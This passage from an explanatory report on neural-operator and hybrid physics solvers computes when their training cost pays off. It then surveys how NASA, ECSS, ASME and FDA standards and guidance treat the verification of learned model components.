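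Huang and colleagues also re-examined the original paper on Fourier neural operators, which reported a 440-fold speedup per solve. In that paper's application, with 30,000 solves, the total time fell from about 18 hours to 12, a 1.5-fold speedup.

The formula applies to hybrid solvers too, though the numbers can be very different. Suppose a classical simulation takes 10 hours and a hybrid one of equal accuracy takes 1 hour. If generating the data and training the network took 900 hours, the hybrid solver makes up that time after 100 runs. Another 200 hours of testing would raise that to about 122 runs. Hybrid solvers are therefore most likely to save time overall when each classical run is slow and engineers need many runs.

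### What standards and regulators ask for

Jakeman and colleagues give the most detailed advice on learned components, but their 16 recommendations are proposals by researchers, not a standard. For extrapolation, they recommend that developers estimate the model's uncertainty under the conditions in which it will be used, including errors from limited training data and imperfect training. They see some progress on this for hybrid models, where reliable equations surround a less reliable component, but much less for models that are entirely learned.

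NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (NASA-STD-7009B, March 2024) contains 43 requirements, which are binding only where a programme, project or office adopts the standard. Its definitions do not mention machine learning, but they count every sub-model as a model, which would include a learned closure. The standard allows engineers to extrapolate beyond the conditions in which they verified and validated a model, provided they stay within the limits where it still functions correctly. This is a weak safeguard for a neural network because the network returns a number for any input, so the developer has to set those limits by testing.

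A handbook by NASA (2026), approved in February, adds non-binding guidance on artificial intelligence. It says that learned models that support critical decisions need the same credibility checks as any other model. It recommends that developers include abnormal conditions and realistic noise in the training data, and validate the models on independent data. It also recommends that engineers report any run that went outside the model's operating limits.

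The European space sector has had its own guidance since November 2024, when ECSS published its *Machine learning handbook*. The handbook covers verification and validation, and recommends running learned functions inside a "safety cage", which serves a similar purpose to the checks and fallbacks described earlier. In the United States, the engineering society ASME has a subcommittee on machine learning, VVUQ 70, which was meeting by November 2022. Its chair, Joshua Kaizer of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, has presented *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*.

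It is unclear how much of the US guidance on medical device simulations applies to hybrid solvers. In November 2023, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published the final version of its guidance under the title *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*. The notice in the Federal Register (2023) limits it to models based on first principles and excludes data-driven ones such as machine learning. A web page on the FDA's *Credibility of Computational Models Program* excludes only "standalone" machine learning models, while FDA training slides list a first-principles model with a data-driven sub-model as a separate, hybrid category. A manufacturer using a blood-flow solver with a learned closure would therefore need to settle with the agency how much of the guidance applies before relying on the results.
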